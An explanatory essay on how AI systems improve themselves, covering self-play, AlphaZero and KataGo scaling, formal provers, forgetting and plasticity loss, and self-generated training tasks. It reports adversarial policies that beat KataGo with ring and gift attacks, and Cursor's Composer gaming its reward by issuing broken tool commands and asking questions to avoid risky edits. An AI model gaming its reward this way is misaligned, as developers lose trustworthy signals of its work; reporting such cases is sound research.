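In a transitive game, a player who beats the current champion also beats everyone the champion beats. A game is cyclic if every player's results average zero over all possible opponents, so each strength comes with a matching weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any game in a broad class is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play reliably improves players only in the transitive part.

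One test of this used Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas. Whoever puts more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. A 5-5-0 split loses to 6-3-1, which loses to 3-4-3, which loses to 5-5-0. Self-play did worse than three methods that keep a population of agents and train new ones against mixtures of them. It also came last in a related game with continuous choices.

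Part of the gap came from the scoring, because Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play's final agent with whole populations. When they kept every agent that self-play had produced, self-play still came last in the related game, but by a smaller margin, and in Blotto it slightly outperformed two of the three other methods. Together, the agents covered more of the game than the final agent did alone.

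If most games were like Blotto, self-play would have a poor record. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggested why it often works in games that people enjoy. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with height representing overall skill and width representing how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow near the tip, so style decides many games between mediocre players but matters less between strong ones, where the more skilled player usually wins.

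The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In their construction, each player uses the order of its first stones to signal an identity number. The two numbers determine who should win, and the other player deliberately loses. Nobody would play like this, but the proof shows that a learner could in principle keep beating its last version for longer than the age of the universe without improving overall.

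To see whether real games have this shape, they built about 1,000 players for each game from standard search programs, varying how far ahead each one looked and including some that tried to lose. They then simulated learning with populations of different sizes. In each round, the weakest player that beat the population on average replaced the population's oldest member. Small populations kept returning to earlier strategies. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, the population reached the strongest players in almost all experiments. In Blotto, by contrast, the number of strategies a player had to mix kept growing as skill increased.

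The evidence for Go is thin because Czarnecki and colleagues could test it only on a 3 × 3 board, whereas people usually play on 19 × 19. Even on the small board, the strongest players had more than one style. Their theory suggests that programs that look ahead need only simple self-play because looking ahead makes even a poorly trained program fairly skilled, so it starts above the widest part of the top.

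### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero learns by repeatedly playing against itself, looking ahead to choose its moves. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.

1. A search program explores possible continuations from the current position. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far.
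2. AlphaZero plays a move that the search favoured, then searches again for the other side, and continues until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the winner.
4. Training changes the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the share of the search that each move received, and its estimate gets closer to the actual result.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search tries 64 continuations. It finds a strong reply to A, so it spends 48 of those tries on B. Training then raises the network's probability for B towards 75%, B's share of the tries. The next time a similar position occurs, the network immediately gives B a high probability, and the search can look further ahead.

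The network therefore always has a better player to imitate, which is the same network aided by search. This differs from the pure self-imitation that Zenil and colleagues analysed, because the search finds consequences that the network missed, and game results correct errors that the network and the search share. AlphaZero also depends less than plain self-play on beating its last version, since the network learns to predict the moves that the search favours.

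This loop is recursive in a limited sense. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to learn from. Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly further gains become harder to achieve.

### How playing strength grows with computation

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex has simple rules and can be played on a board of any size. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions of them during training, and had these play each other.

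Jones reported playing strength as an Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Elo ratings normally have no natural zero, but the Hex program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones set perfect play at zero. Most self-play projects lack a fixed outside standard like this.

In each training run, the rating started at the level of random play, rose, and then levelled off at a height that depended on the network. Taking the best network for each amount of computation, Jones found that:

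- ten times the computation added about 500 points, on every board size, until play was perfect
- a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games
- each increase in board size, such as from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9, multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by 7
- the same increase multiplied the computation needed for any improvement over random play by 4

Perfect play on the 9 × 9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics processor. If the factor of 7 held up to 19 × 19, perfect play there would take about 280 million times as much computation. Jones also found that results on small boards predicted those on larger ones, and saw none of the sudden jumps one might expect if the networks had discovered a few key insights.

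The rule that ten times the computation adds 500 points gives a value for Millidge's multiplier k, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's. If every round uses the same amount of computation, the second round adds 150 points, the third 88, the fourth 62 and the eleventh 21. The multiplier rises from about 0.6 at first to about 0.9 by the twelfth round, and approaches 1 without reaching it. The gains always shrink, but their total has no limit until the program plays perfectly, so shrinking gains alone don't show that a system is close to a ceiling.

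Jones suggests a simple model that gives the same two-thirds figure. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. If Hex works like this, a network with more computation wins by trying more strategies and keeping the best, without getting more efficient at finding good ones.

More computation during training can also reduce the computation needed during play. A network trained with ten times as much computation reached the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search.

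*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that AlphaZero's method follows relationships in Connect Four and Pentago similar to those in Hex. In all three games, better networks produce better training data, but progress still slows.

### KataGo over six years

KataGo, an open-source Go program, uses an improved version of AlphaZero's method. Its developers published a detailed record of a run from December 2019 to June 2020. For each point in the run, the table gives KataGo's own rating of the strongest network used for self-play or trained alongside it. A block is a group of layers in the network.

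| Days of self-play | Network size | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 blocks | −1184 |
| 1.75 | 10 blocks | −280 |
| 7.5 | 15 blocks | 512 |
| 15.5 | 20 blocks | 959 |
| 38.5 | 20 blocks | 1293 |
| 78 | 40 blocks | 1554 |
| 117 | 40 blocks | 1687 |
| 145.5 | 40 blocks | 1690 |
| 150 | 40 blocks, smaller training steps | 1788 |
| 157 | 40 blocks, even smaller training steps | 1919 |

For the first 117 days, the program used no outside games, although its developers gave it some Go-specific inputs. Each doubling of training time added about 500 rating points in the first week and about 250 from day 15 to day 117. The gain per doubling of computation was smaller, because the developers increased the number of graphics processors from 28 to 46 and enlarged the network several times. All ratings are for a fixed number of search steps, which favours large networks because each of their steps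 takes more computation.

Between day 117 and day 145, the rating rose by only 3 points, where the earlier trend would have added about 80. The developers experimented with outside data during this period, with mixed results. They then cut the step size twice, and the rating rose by 229 points in under 12 days. They attribute the large gains at the end to the smaller steps rather than the outside data. That explanation fits the river-valley picture of Wen and colleagues. Self-play had not reached its limit on day 145, even though the rating had almost stopped rising.

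The developers also made each run more efficient than the last by improving the method between runs, which self-play can't do. Their first serious run took 7 days. The second, in 2019, surpassed the first after three and a half days, with fewer processors. The third took 12 to 14 days to surpass the level that the second had reached in 19, and the developers estimated that it learned 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently.

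In November 2020, the KataGo project opened a public training run that continued from the end of its private one. By spring 2026, volunteers had contributed over 95 million training games and the project had published 944 networks, according to its website. Few if any other self-improving systems have gone through so many rounds of training.

The developers changed the method during the public run, introducing a 60-block network and a new search algorithm in 2022, a more efficient network design in 2023, and a larger version of that design in 2024. In March 2026, an outside contributor used a new optimiser to train a network of the same size and design as the project's latest one, mostly on the project's existing games. It became the highest-rated network on KataGo's list. Years of official training had evidently not extracted everything useful from the games, so at that point a better training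 method was more useful than additional games.

In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, KataGo's lead developer, lightvector, expects ratings in most games to rise with the logarithm of the amount of learning. He also warns against reading too much into large rating differences. A network rated 1,150 points above another should beat it about 750 times for every loss, but nobody has measured that. The difference means only that the two networks are six steps apart, with the networks at each step beating slightly weaker ones by three to one. Skill also has more than one dimension, which a single rating can't show. According to the project's website, the ratings may be slightly inflated because they come from games against other KataGo networks.

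### Leela Chess Zero and the limits of one loop

Leela Chess Zero, another volunteer project, uses AlphaZero's method for chess. *Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, April 2026) reposts a report from the team about putting BT4, one of its networks, back into the self-play loop. The team tried several approaches, such as resetting and retraining parts of the network, but each one only brought it back to its previous strength. These were a few experiments in a year when the project also lost a storage server, so they don't prove that more self-play would be useless, but they are a reason not to assume that it will always make a network stronger.

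Chess engines still have room for improvement. The rival engine Stockfish, which its developers improve by changing the program and its network, gained up to 46 points with Stockfish 18 and up to 44 more with Stockfish 19. Leela has remained competitive with earlier versions of Stockfish. Rebel reports in *Further testing Leela-0.32* that Leela scored 52.6% against Stockfish 17.1, equivalent to a lead of about 18 points. Jouni, in *Lzero is number 5. engine?*, cites a different competition in which Leela ranked fifth. The two engines need different hardware, so these results depend heavily on the machines the organisers use. In its 2026 report, the Leela team credits much of its recent progress to one developer's work on the software that runs the network.

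### Opponents trained to exploit a superhuman program

A rising rating shows that a program does better against the opponents in its pool. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained only to beat KataGo. They won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human.

The adversarial policies beat KataGo without playing Go well. The best-known attack gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring, which KataGo fails to predict. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that this attack won all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that plays without search and is about as strong as one of the 100 best players in Europe. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry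 it out without a computer's help.

This is the kind of cycle Balduzzi and colleagues described. KataGo beats strong human players, the attacker beats KataGo, and a strong human could presumably beat the attacker, whose ordinary play is poor. Such cycles are therefore more common at high levels of skill than KataGo's record against normal opponents would suggest. Self-play had not exposed the weakness because nothing in training led either copy of KataGo to build such positions.

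In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding hand-written positions based on the ring attack to their main training run. A year later, the researchers attacked the strongest network again. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a modified ring attack still worked, and so did a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason. The gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo with a search of 512 steps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues had also found that the original weakness survived in versions of KataGo trained to resist it.

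KataGo became stronger on average over these years, but it did not become reliable in every position. Each defence trained it against attacks that people had already found, and a new attacker could look for others. Training against an attacker that kept learning would be closer to the population methods, but it would take more compute, and the attacker could keep finding new weaknesses as KataGo fixed old ones.

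Self-play also leaves less dramatic gaps. For some experimental networks, the developers started 5% to 10% of the self-play games from human games or other outside sources, so that the program would see positions it rarely reached by itself (KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*). Skill also carries over only partly from one board size to another, even though the rules are the same. A contributor spent months adapting the official networks to boards larger than 19 × 19. The adapted network should be stronger by many hundreds of points on boards with sides in the high 20s, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*.

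### Formal proof: a checker instead of an opponent

Computers can check mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. Lean uses a small trusted program, called the kernel, to check every step of reasoning (*OptProver*, 2026). A prover, a system that writes proofs, can use the result of the kernel's check as its reward.

A valid proof stays valid whatever later versions of the prover do, so cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors can't occur in formal proof. Developers can add every theorem the system proves to a library and never have to remove one. The objective is also fixed, because the kernel that checks proofs doesn't change as the prover improves.

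In self-play, the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, so games stay close and both wins and losses remain informative. A proof checker does not make problems harder as the prover improves, so formal provers depend on a supply of new problems at the right level of difficulty.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, automatically translated informal mathematics written by people into about 80 million formal problems, then trained on them with reinforcement learning. AlphaProof produced most of the proofs itself.

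For a hard problem, AlphaProof added a second phase in which it generated many variants of the problem and trained only on those and the original. Suppose the prover would find the original proof once in a billion attempts. It would almost never receive a reward, but it might prove a special case once in ten attempts, and what it learned could help it prove the next variant. The variants make up for the lack of an opponent by giving the prover problems near the limit of its ability. AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students.

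*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists the results of later provers. Harmonic's Aristotle, which combines a trained model with tree search and informal reasoning, reached the gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult contest for North American undergraduates, while AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12.

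These competitions are good tests because people write new problems every year and the provers cannot influence them. The scores don't measure self-improvement, though, because they compare finished systems from different groups, and those systems also differ in their language models, tools and search methods. A score of 12 out of 12 also leaves no room to show further progress. To measure self-improvement, a developer would have to report one system's score on a fixed set of unseen problems after each round of training.

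Research mathematics is a harder test, and the amount of human help varies. Aristotle and AxiomProver have each formalised solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Gauss, a system from Math, Inc., produced about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify prize-winning proofs about packing spheres as densely as possible. It built on a detailed human-written plan for the proof in 8 dimensions, but worked from the original paper for 24 dimensions. Numina-Lean-Agent worked with two human experts to formalise another theorem.

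The checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, if a translator mistakenly writes a theorem about every natural number smaller than zero, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about all such numbers, because none exist. Such mistakes do limited harm in training, where a strange but correct theorem can still be useful practice, but they matter more when someone relies on the result.

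### What makes these domains favourable

The clearest evidence for sustained self-improvement comes from Hex. The networks improved over a whole run without human help, a check with an outside program confirmed this, and the best networks reached perfect play. KataGo went through far more rounds, but its developers kept changing the network, optimiser and search, so nobody knows how strong it would be today if they had kept the 2020 method. In both cases, each equal gain in rating took more computation than the last, so neither is evidence that self-improvement accelerates.

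This success is partly due to exact rules. A program can use them to determine the result of every move and who has won, so it can produce correct training data without contact with the world. Exact rules also address the objection that updates have no fixed objective, at least in games where skill matters more than style. They aren't enough on their own, since Blotto's rules are just as exact and self-play doesn't reliably improve play there.

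Fast trials that need little computing matter as much as clear results. Jones used about 500 hours of graphics-processor time to train all the Hex networks. If the 95 million games in KataGo's public run had each taken an hour and been played one after another, the run would have taken nearly 11,000 years. A system that has to wait for a laboratory experiment or a building project can't learn at this rate, even if the result is clear.

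A program can't raise its score by influencing the rules of Go or Lean's kernel, which checks proofs. Formal proof loses some of this protection when the system also writes the statements to be proved, because it can then be rewarded for proving theorems that are trivial or that don't mean what they appear to. Go doesn't have this problem because the game is fixed.

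## Forgetting and lost ability to learn when data keeps arriving

The argument's fourth premise is that improvement lasts as more data arrives. KataGo had an advantage here because the rules of Go never change, so most of what it learned stayed useful. What a model learns from the world, or from its own changing output, may not stay useful.

In the scaling-law experiments, every batch came from the same source, so a training step that improved the model on one batch usually improved it on earlier batches too. In a shifting stream, the content changes. Web pages from 2024 differ from those from 2013, and a developer may train a model on mathematics one month and medicine the next. Even when the world stays the same, a system that produces its own data has a shifting stream because its output changes as it learns.

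A model trained on data that changes over time can lose old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Long training can also make a model worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity.

### How a training step erases an old skill

Suppose a model predicts the cost of a fruit basket from two parameters, the price of an apple and the price of a pear, which both start at zero. In its first task, every basket contains one apple and one pear and costs 4. Training raises both prices equally until each is 2 and the predictions are correct. In its second task, every basket contains a single apple and costs 3. Training raises the apple price to 3 but leaves the pear price at 2, because none of these baskets contains a pear. The model now gets the second task right but predicts 5 instead of 4 for the first.

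An apple price of 3 and a pear price of 1 would solve both tasks. Training does not reach this solution because the gradient for the second task contains no information about the first.

Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. Here it leads to the right prices, 3 and 1, but the developer has to keep the old data and use part of every update to train on it again.

Another remedy limits how far the weights can move. If a penalty for changing the apple price counts as much as the error on the new task, the price stops at 2.5, and the model is wrong by 0.5 on both tasks. More refined methods protect mainly the weights that mattered for the old task, which doesn't help here because both prices mattered equally.

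Merging averages the weights from before and after the second task. It takes almost no compute, but here it gives an apple price of 2.5 and the same two errors.

Extra capacity gives the model room for both skills but requires more computation. If the model had only a single price for all fruit, and the first task required a price of 2 and the second a price of 3, no amount of replay would let it get both tasks right.

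### Forgetting in language models

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested these remedies on a real data stream in *TiC-LM*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024, one month at a time. They compared its loss with that of a model trained from scratch on all the months together.

Without replay, the updated model's loss on earlier months was 0.082 nats higher on average. For comparison, the corrected scaling-law constants imply that unlimited text would lower the loss of Chinchilla, a much larger model, by only about 0.07. When half of each month's training text came from earlier months, the gap shrank to 0.007, but the loss on the current month rose by 0.018. Dividing the training equally among all the months so far almost closed the gap but raised the loss on the current month by 0.055. By the end, less than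 1% of this version's training text was new.

Limiting weight changes worked less well. A method that protects the weights most important for earlier months reduced the gap only to 0.055, and it raised the current month's loss more than half-and-half replay did. It also needed more memory and time per step.

Replay can do harm when old material is out of date. It improved predictions of answers to mathematics questions and of the documentation for NumPy, an old programming library, but worsened predictions for PyTorch, a newer library that changes faster. The model retained facts from Wikipedia fairly well without replay, possibly because it could learn them again from later web pages.

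Developers can also choose which old examples to repeat. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) applied a scheduling rule from flashcard software that repeats each example according to how quickly the learner forgets it. Plain continued training had lowered accuracy on old knowledge, and the rule recovered 5 to 37 percentage points of that loss across models of different sizes.

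If the old data is unavailable, a language model can write a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, taught a small model to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and then add in modular arithmetic. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. The forgetting disappeared when, before each new task, the model generated examples of the old ones to train on. The limit that Zenil and colleagues found for pure self-imitation is not a problem here, because replay only needs to reproduce what the model already learned.

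The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a public model with about a billion parameters, while it learned a language for designing computer chips. Marek and colleagues had the original model generate text and penalised the new one for changing its predictions on that text. This almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three tests of general knowledge and science. Training the model to imitate another developer's text caused more forgetting than using no replay. Developers have begun to combine a model's original training data with text that the unmodified model generated. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting an open model, Nemotron 3 Super, in this way.

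Replay can't help a model that has no spare capacity. After Marek's team pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, it could get better at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model of the same size pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could get better at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of fixed size that keeps receiving data moves steadily from the first condition towards the second.

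Ordinary development seems to cause less forgetting than these experiments, which were designed to study it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 publicly available models with the versions they came from. The study checked each test question separately, because a model that forgets 10% of the answers and learns a different 10% keeps the same average score. It found low to moderate forgetting overall, with larger losses in questions about culture, and large gains in mathematics and logic when base models were trained to reason. Larger models forgot less. Merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting.

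Even these losses may be overestimates. Suppose a model reliably answers 60% of the questions on a four-choice test correctly and picks at random on the rest, so that it scores 70%. If it takes the test twice with no training in between, it will on average get 7.5% of the questions right the first time and wrong the second. Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing would subtract only 3 of those percentage points and count the other 4.5 as forgetting. Some apparent losses are also failures to express knowledge. For example, a model specialised in programming may bury the right answer in computer code.

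Most of these comparisons cover a single stage of training, but companies now train models in several stages and revise them after release. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on a sequence of tasks weakened general ability, instruction following and safety behaviour. It argues that researchers should measure forgetting across the whole sequence.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

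Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers from people or another model, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on mathematics, science questions, software tool use, and a robot task. When reinforcement learning improved a model on the new task, the model's scores on unrelated tests barely changed. When supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task, the model lost old abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found the same difference across several models and tasks.

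Shenfeld's team traced forgetting to how far the model's answers move. They measured this on the new task with D, the mismatch between the old and new models' probabilities that appears in the formula for self-imitation. D alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models and 96% in a small image network.

The image network was shown a digit and had to answer with any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. For a 4, the correct answers were 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever correct answer the network is already most likely to give, so its behaviour changes little. Supervised training may use a different correct answer as the label. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to what the network already did, it forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's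 advantage therefore comes from the training data, not the algorithm.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, objected that such comparisons used narrow tasks or old datasets that the model might have already been trained on. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy. GRPO and GSPO are standard forms of reinforcement learning, and CPO is the team's method.

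| Training method | Each task, just after training on it | All five tasks, at the end | Outside tests (59.5% before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

Reinforcement learning lost 11 to 14 points between the first and second columns, while supervised training lost 22. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, as the earlier papers had found, but its losses were still large after only five tasks. A system that improves itself over many rounds is closer to this experiment than to one with a single new task.

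CPO penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. The result is promising because CPO needs no old data, though nobody outside the team appears to have tested it yet.

Reinforcement learning also has drawbacks. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal structure than supervised training but learned the new task more slowly. *TSRL* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning typically needs much more interaction data, and that using it after supervised training may not fully restore what the supervised phase erased.

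### Losing the ability to learn

A model that forgot nothing could still stop improving if it lost the ability to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested for this loss in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using a long series of image tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 pictures. It was then tested on 200 new pictures before moving on to another pair. The tasks stayed equally difficult on average, and memory of earlier pairs did not count towards the score, so a falling score would mean the network was learning less well.

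The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a network with no hidden layers, and some did worse. The step size affected when the decline began, but no step size prevented it.

Inside declining networks, the researchers saw three changes:

- many units became inactive, so they contributed almost nothing and training hardly changed them
- the weights grew, so a step of the same size changed them by a smaller proportion
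- the remaining units became more alike, which left the network with fewer distinct features to build on

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few little-used units during training. It scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Occasionally, it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the reset unit doesn't affect the network's predictions at first. It then protects the unit from another reset until it has had time to learn something useful. One layer of 512 units had about one reset every 200 steps. The networks kept their ability to learn throughout the experiment's 5,000 tasks. Weight decay also prevented the loss of ability to learn.

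The same problem occurred in reinforcement learning, even when the task did not change. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about 3 million time steps, but then its performance collapsed, and by 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Its data had changed even though the floor had not, because the data depended on how the robot moved. With resets and a little weight decay, the robot kept improving for all 50 million steps. However, the Leela Chess Zero team found that resets don't always produce new gains.

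### Plasticity in large language models

These networks were small by today's standards. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested whether greater size solves the problem. They trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

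At first, practice with other languages helped most models to learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The two smallest models started to decline after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh. The researchers fitted this formula for the start of the decline:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training, and P is the number of parameters, excluding token embeddings. Doubling the model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly agrees with Springer and colleagues' earlier finding that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens.

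The same formula predicts that the decline would come at about 540 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of all public human text. Such a model might never reach that point by training on human text, but a system that generates its own data could. The prediction is little more than a guess, though, because the model is 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment.

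Three small models also became worse at learning when they trained on an unchanging mix of all eight languages from the start. After 475 billion tokens of mixed text, the model with 27 million parameters was worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test. When the languages took turns, this happened after 320 billion tokens. Scaling laws for fresh data can therefore hold for the text a model trains on while its ability to learn something different declines.

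The effect was fairly small in these experiments, and its cause is unknown. In one model, more than 95% of the units in a single layer became almost inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model declined most, and its share of inactive units did not rise after the fifth cycle. Growth in the weights and changes in the models' attention to earlier text did not consistently match the decline either. A remedy that targets only one of these signs may therefore fail in some models.

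### Systems that learn from their users

Most companies avoid these problems by freezing a model's weights before release. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. The best-documented exceptions to this freezing come from Cursor, which makes software for programmers.

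Cursor's Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether people accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of their reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, so it does best to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated model and collect data for the next step.

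Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mainly learned to avoid unwanted suggestions, which is useful to programmers but weak evidence that it became better at writing code. Cursor doesn't describe a controlled comparison for these figures.

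The evidence is better for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a system that turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, tests the result for serious losses of ability, and releases it. Cursor described the method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, and can release a new version as often as every five hours.

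Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. They support the claim that updates based on use improved the product, but they don't show whether the gains continued from one update to the next. To find out, Cursor could keep an old version running for a random group of users and measure how the gap between it and newer versions changes over several months.

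Cursor's engineers also had to change the reward after noticing two problems. They at first discarded examples in which Composer gave an invalid command to a software tool, so the model learned to give broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Composer is therefore not yet a clear case of sustained self-improvement. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2 and 2.5 both build on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, so they also depend on another company's training.

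### Updating a model or starting again

In the web-page experiment, Li's team trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years, on 1.16 trillion tokens in total. A single model updated every month used 440 billion. With replay and a shrinking step size, the updated model matched the retrained models on earlier months and did better on the current month, when the latest retrained model could be almost two years old.

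However, the last retrained model used only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated one. It averaged 50.6% on 22 standard tasks, compared with 49.3% to 50.1% for the models updated with replay. *TiC-LM* also found that updated models did worse than retrained ones when both were trained on the same number of tokens. Updating saves computation when a developer needs a current model every month, but training from scratch is better when the developer needs only one good model and still has the old data.

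Dohare's team found that earlier training can initially help a network learn new material but later hinder it. They trained a network to recognise five kinds of object, then added five more at a time until there were 100, while still training it on the earlier ones. At each stage, they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same pictures. The updated network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after 40 kinds, and its final accuracy was 5% lower. Resetting little-used units removed this disadvantage.

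Continued training on new data is most likely to help when the model has spare capacity, the new data resembles the old, and the developer can replay enough of the old data that still matters. It can also help when the new data is very different. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes models that learned a new language better when training continued from an existing model, with some of the old text mixed in, than when it started from scratch. Retraining from scratch becomes more attractive as the model runs out of spare capacity or learns more slowly.

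A self-improving system can also store the games, proofs or checked solutions from each round outside the network. A new network can then learn from all of them without inheriting the old one's inactive units. KataGo's highest-rated network of March 2026 learned mostly from stored games, with the help of a new optimiser.

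## Language models trained on their own tasks and answers

A Go program can generate unlimited practice games from the rules of Go. Language models have no equivalent rules, so researchers have tried letting them set their own exercises. In the full version of this approach, a model writes questions, answers them, judges its answers, and trains on the result. The improved model then writes the next set of questions. About a dozen methods now work this way, and a few research groups have run them long enough to show what happens after the first gains.

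### From STaR to R-Zero

The first versions automated only part of the loop. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before answering each question, but people had supplied the questions and the correct answers. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer and had it write reasoning that led there. They then trained the model on both kinds of reasoning and repeated the cycle.

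R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, does without both. It starts with two copies of one language model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe how a round works:

1. The challenger writes a batch of questions, and the solver answers each one several times.
2. The solver's most common answer to a question becomes the answer key, whether or not it is right.
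3. The challenger earns most when half of the solver's answers match the key. It loses some of this reward if the question is worded like others in the batch. Reinforcement learning then makes well-rewarded kinds of question more likely.
4. The retrained challenger writes a larger set of questions, and a filter removes those on which the solver agrees with itself too much or too little.
5. The solver trains on the rest, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the key and 0 for any other.

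If s is the share of answers that match the key, the challenger's reward before the deduction is the smaller of s and 1 − s. With ten answers, a question earns nothing if all ten match and 0.5 if five do. The reward is meant to favor questions that the solver gets right about half the time, because it learns little from those it always or never gets right. But the reward measures agreement rather than correctness, so an ambiguous question that splits the solver's answers evenly earns as much as a hard one that does.

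An answer key chosen by a vote among the solver's own attempts can be wrong. Suppose the solver gets the right answer in four attempts out of ten. If the other six answers all differ, the vote picks the right one and training makes it more likely. But if five of those six give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote and the solver is trained to repeat it.

Language models that train on their own tasks and answers have already learned from a huge amount of human text, and their questions come from that text. Developers describe these methods as "zero data", which is true only of the self-training phase.

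### Why a model can gain from itself

A model trained only to imitate its own answers becomes at best a copy of itself. For the model to improve, something in the training loop has to make the training answers better than its average answer. There are two main accounts of what does this.

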